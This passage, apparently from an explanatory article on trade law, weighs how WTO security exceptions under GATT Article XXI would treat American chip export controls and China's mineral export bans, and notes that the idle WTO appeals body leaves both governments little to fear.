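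A panel that followed these cases would probably scrutinize the American chip rules. The emergency argument is weak while the two presidents publicly praise their friendship. The clause on supplying a military establishment is more promising, and a narrow aim helps there. BIS can point to Chinese weapons laboratories that bought American chips, and the word "indirectly" allows it to argue from military-civil fusion. No panel has decided whether the clause covers a ban that also stops hospitals from buying chips.

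The recent bargaining would weaken the defence. It is hard to argue that essential security requires refusing a chip after licensing a similar one for a 25 per cent tariff, or that it requires a rule after suspending that rule in exchange for rare earths. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists a ban on imports from countries that tolerate chip smuggling among the penalties BIS may consider. Such a ban would be even harder to justify, because the blocked goods would have no military connection.

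China also has trouble justifying some of its export controls under WTO rules. In 2014 it lost a case that the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought against its limits on rare-earth exports, which it had defended as conservation. It dropped those quotas and now describes its mineral controls as security measures. Its ban on sales to American military users fits the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT well, but its ban on selling gallium to anyone in the United States fits much less well.

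Neither government has much to fear from a WTO ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since before 2020, so the body has no judges, and a member that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. Even a final ruling would only have let China retaliate, and China restricted gallium and germanium exports seven months after filing its complaint, without waiting for a ruling.
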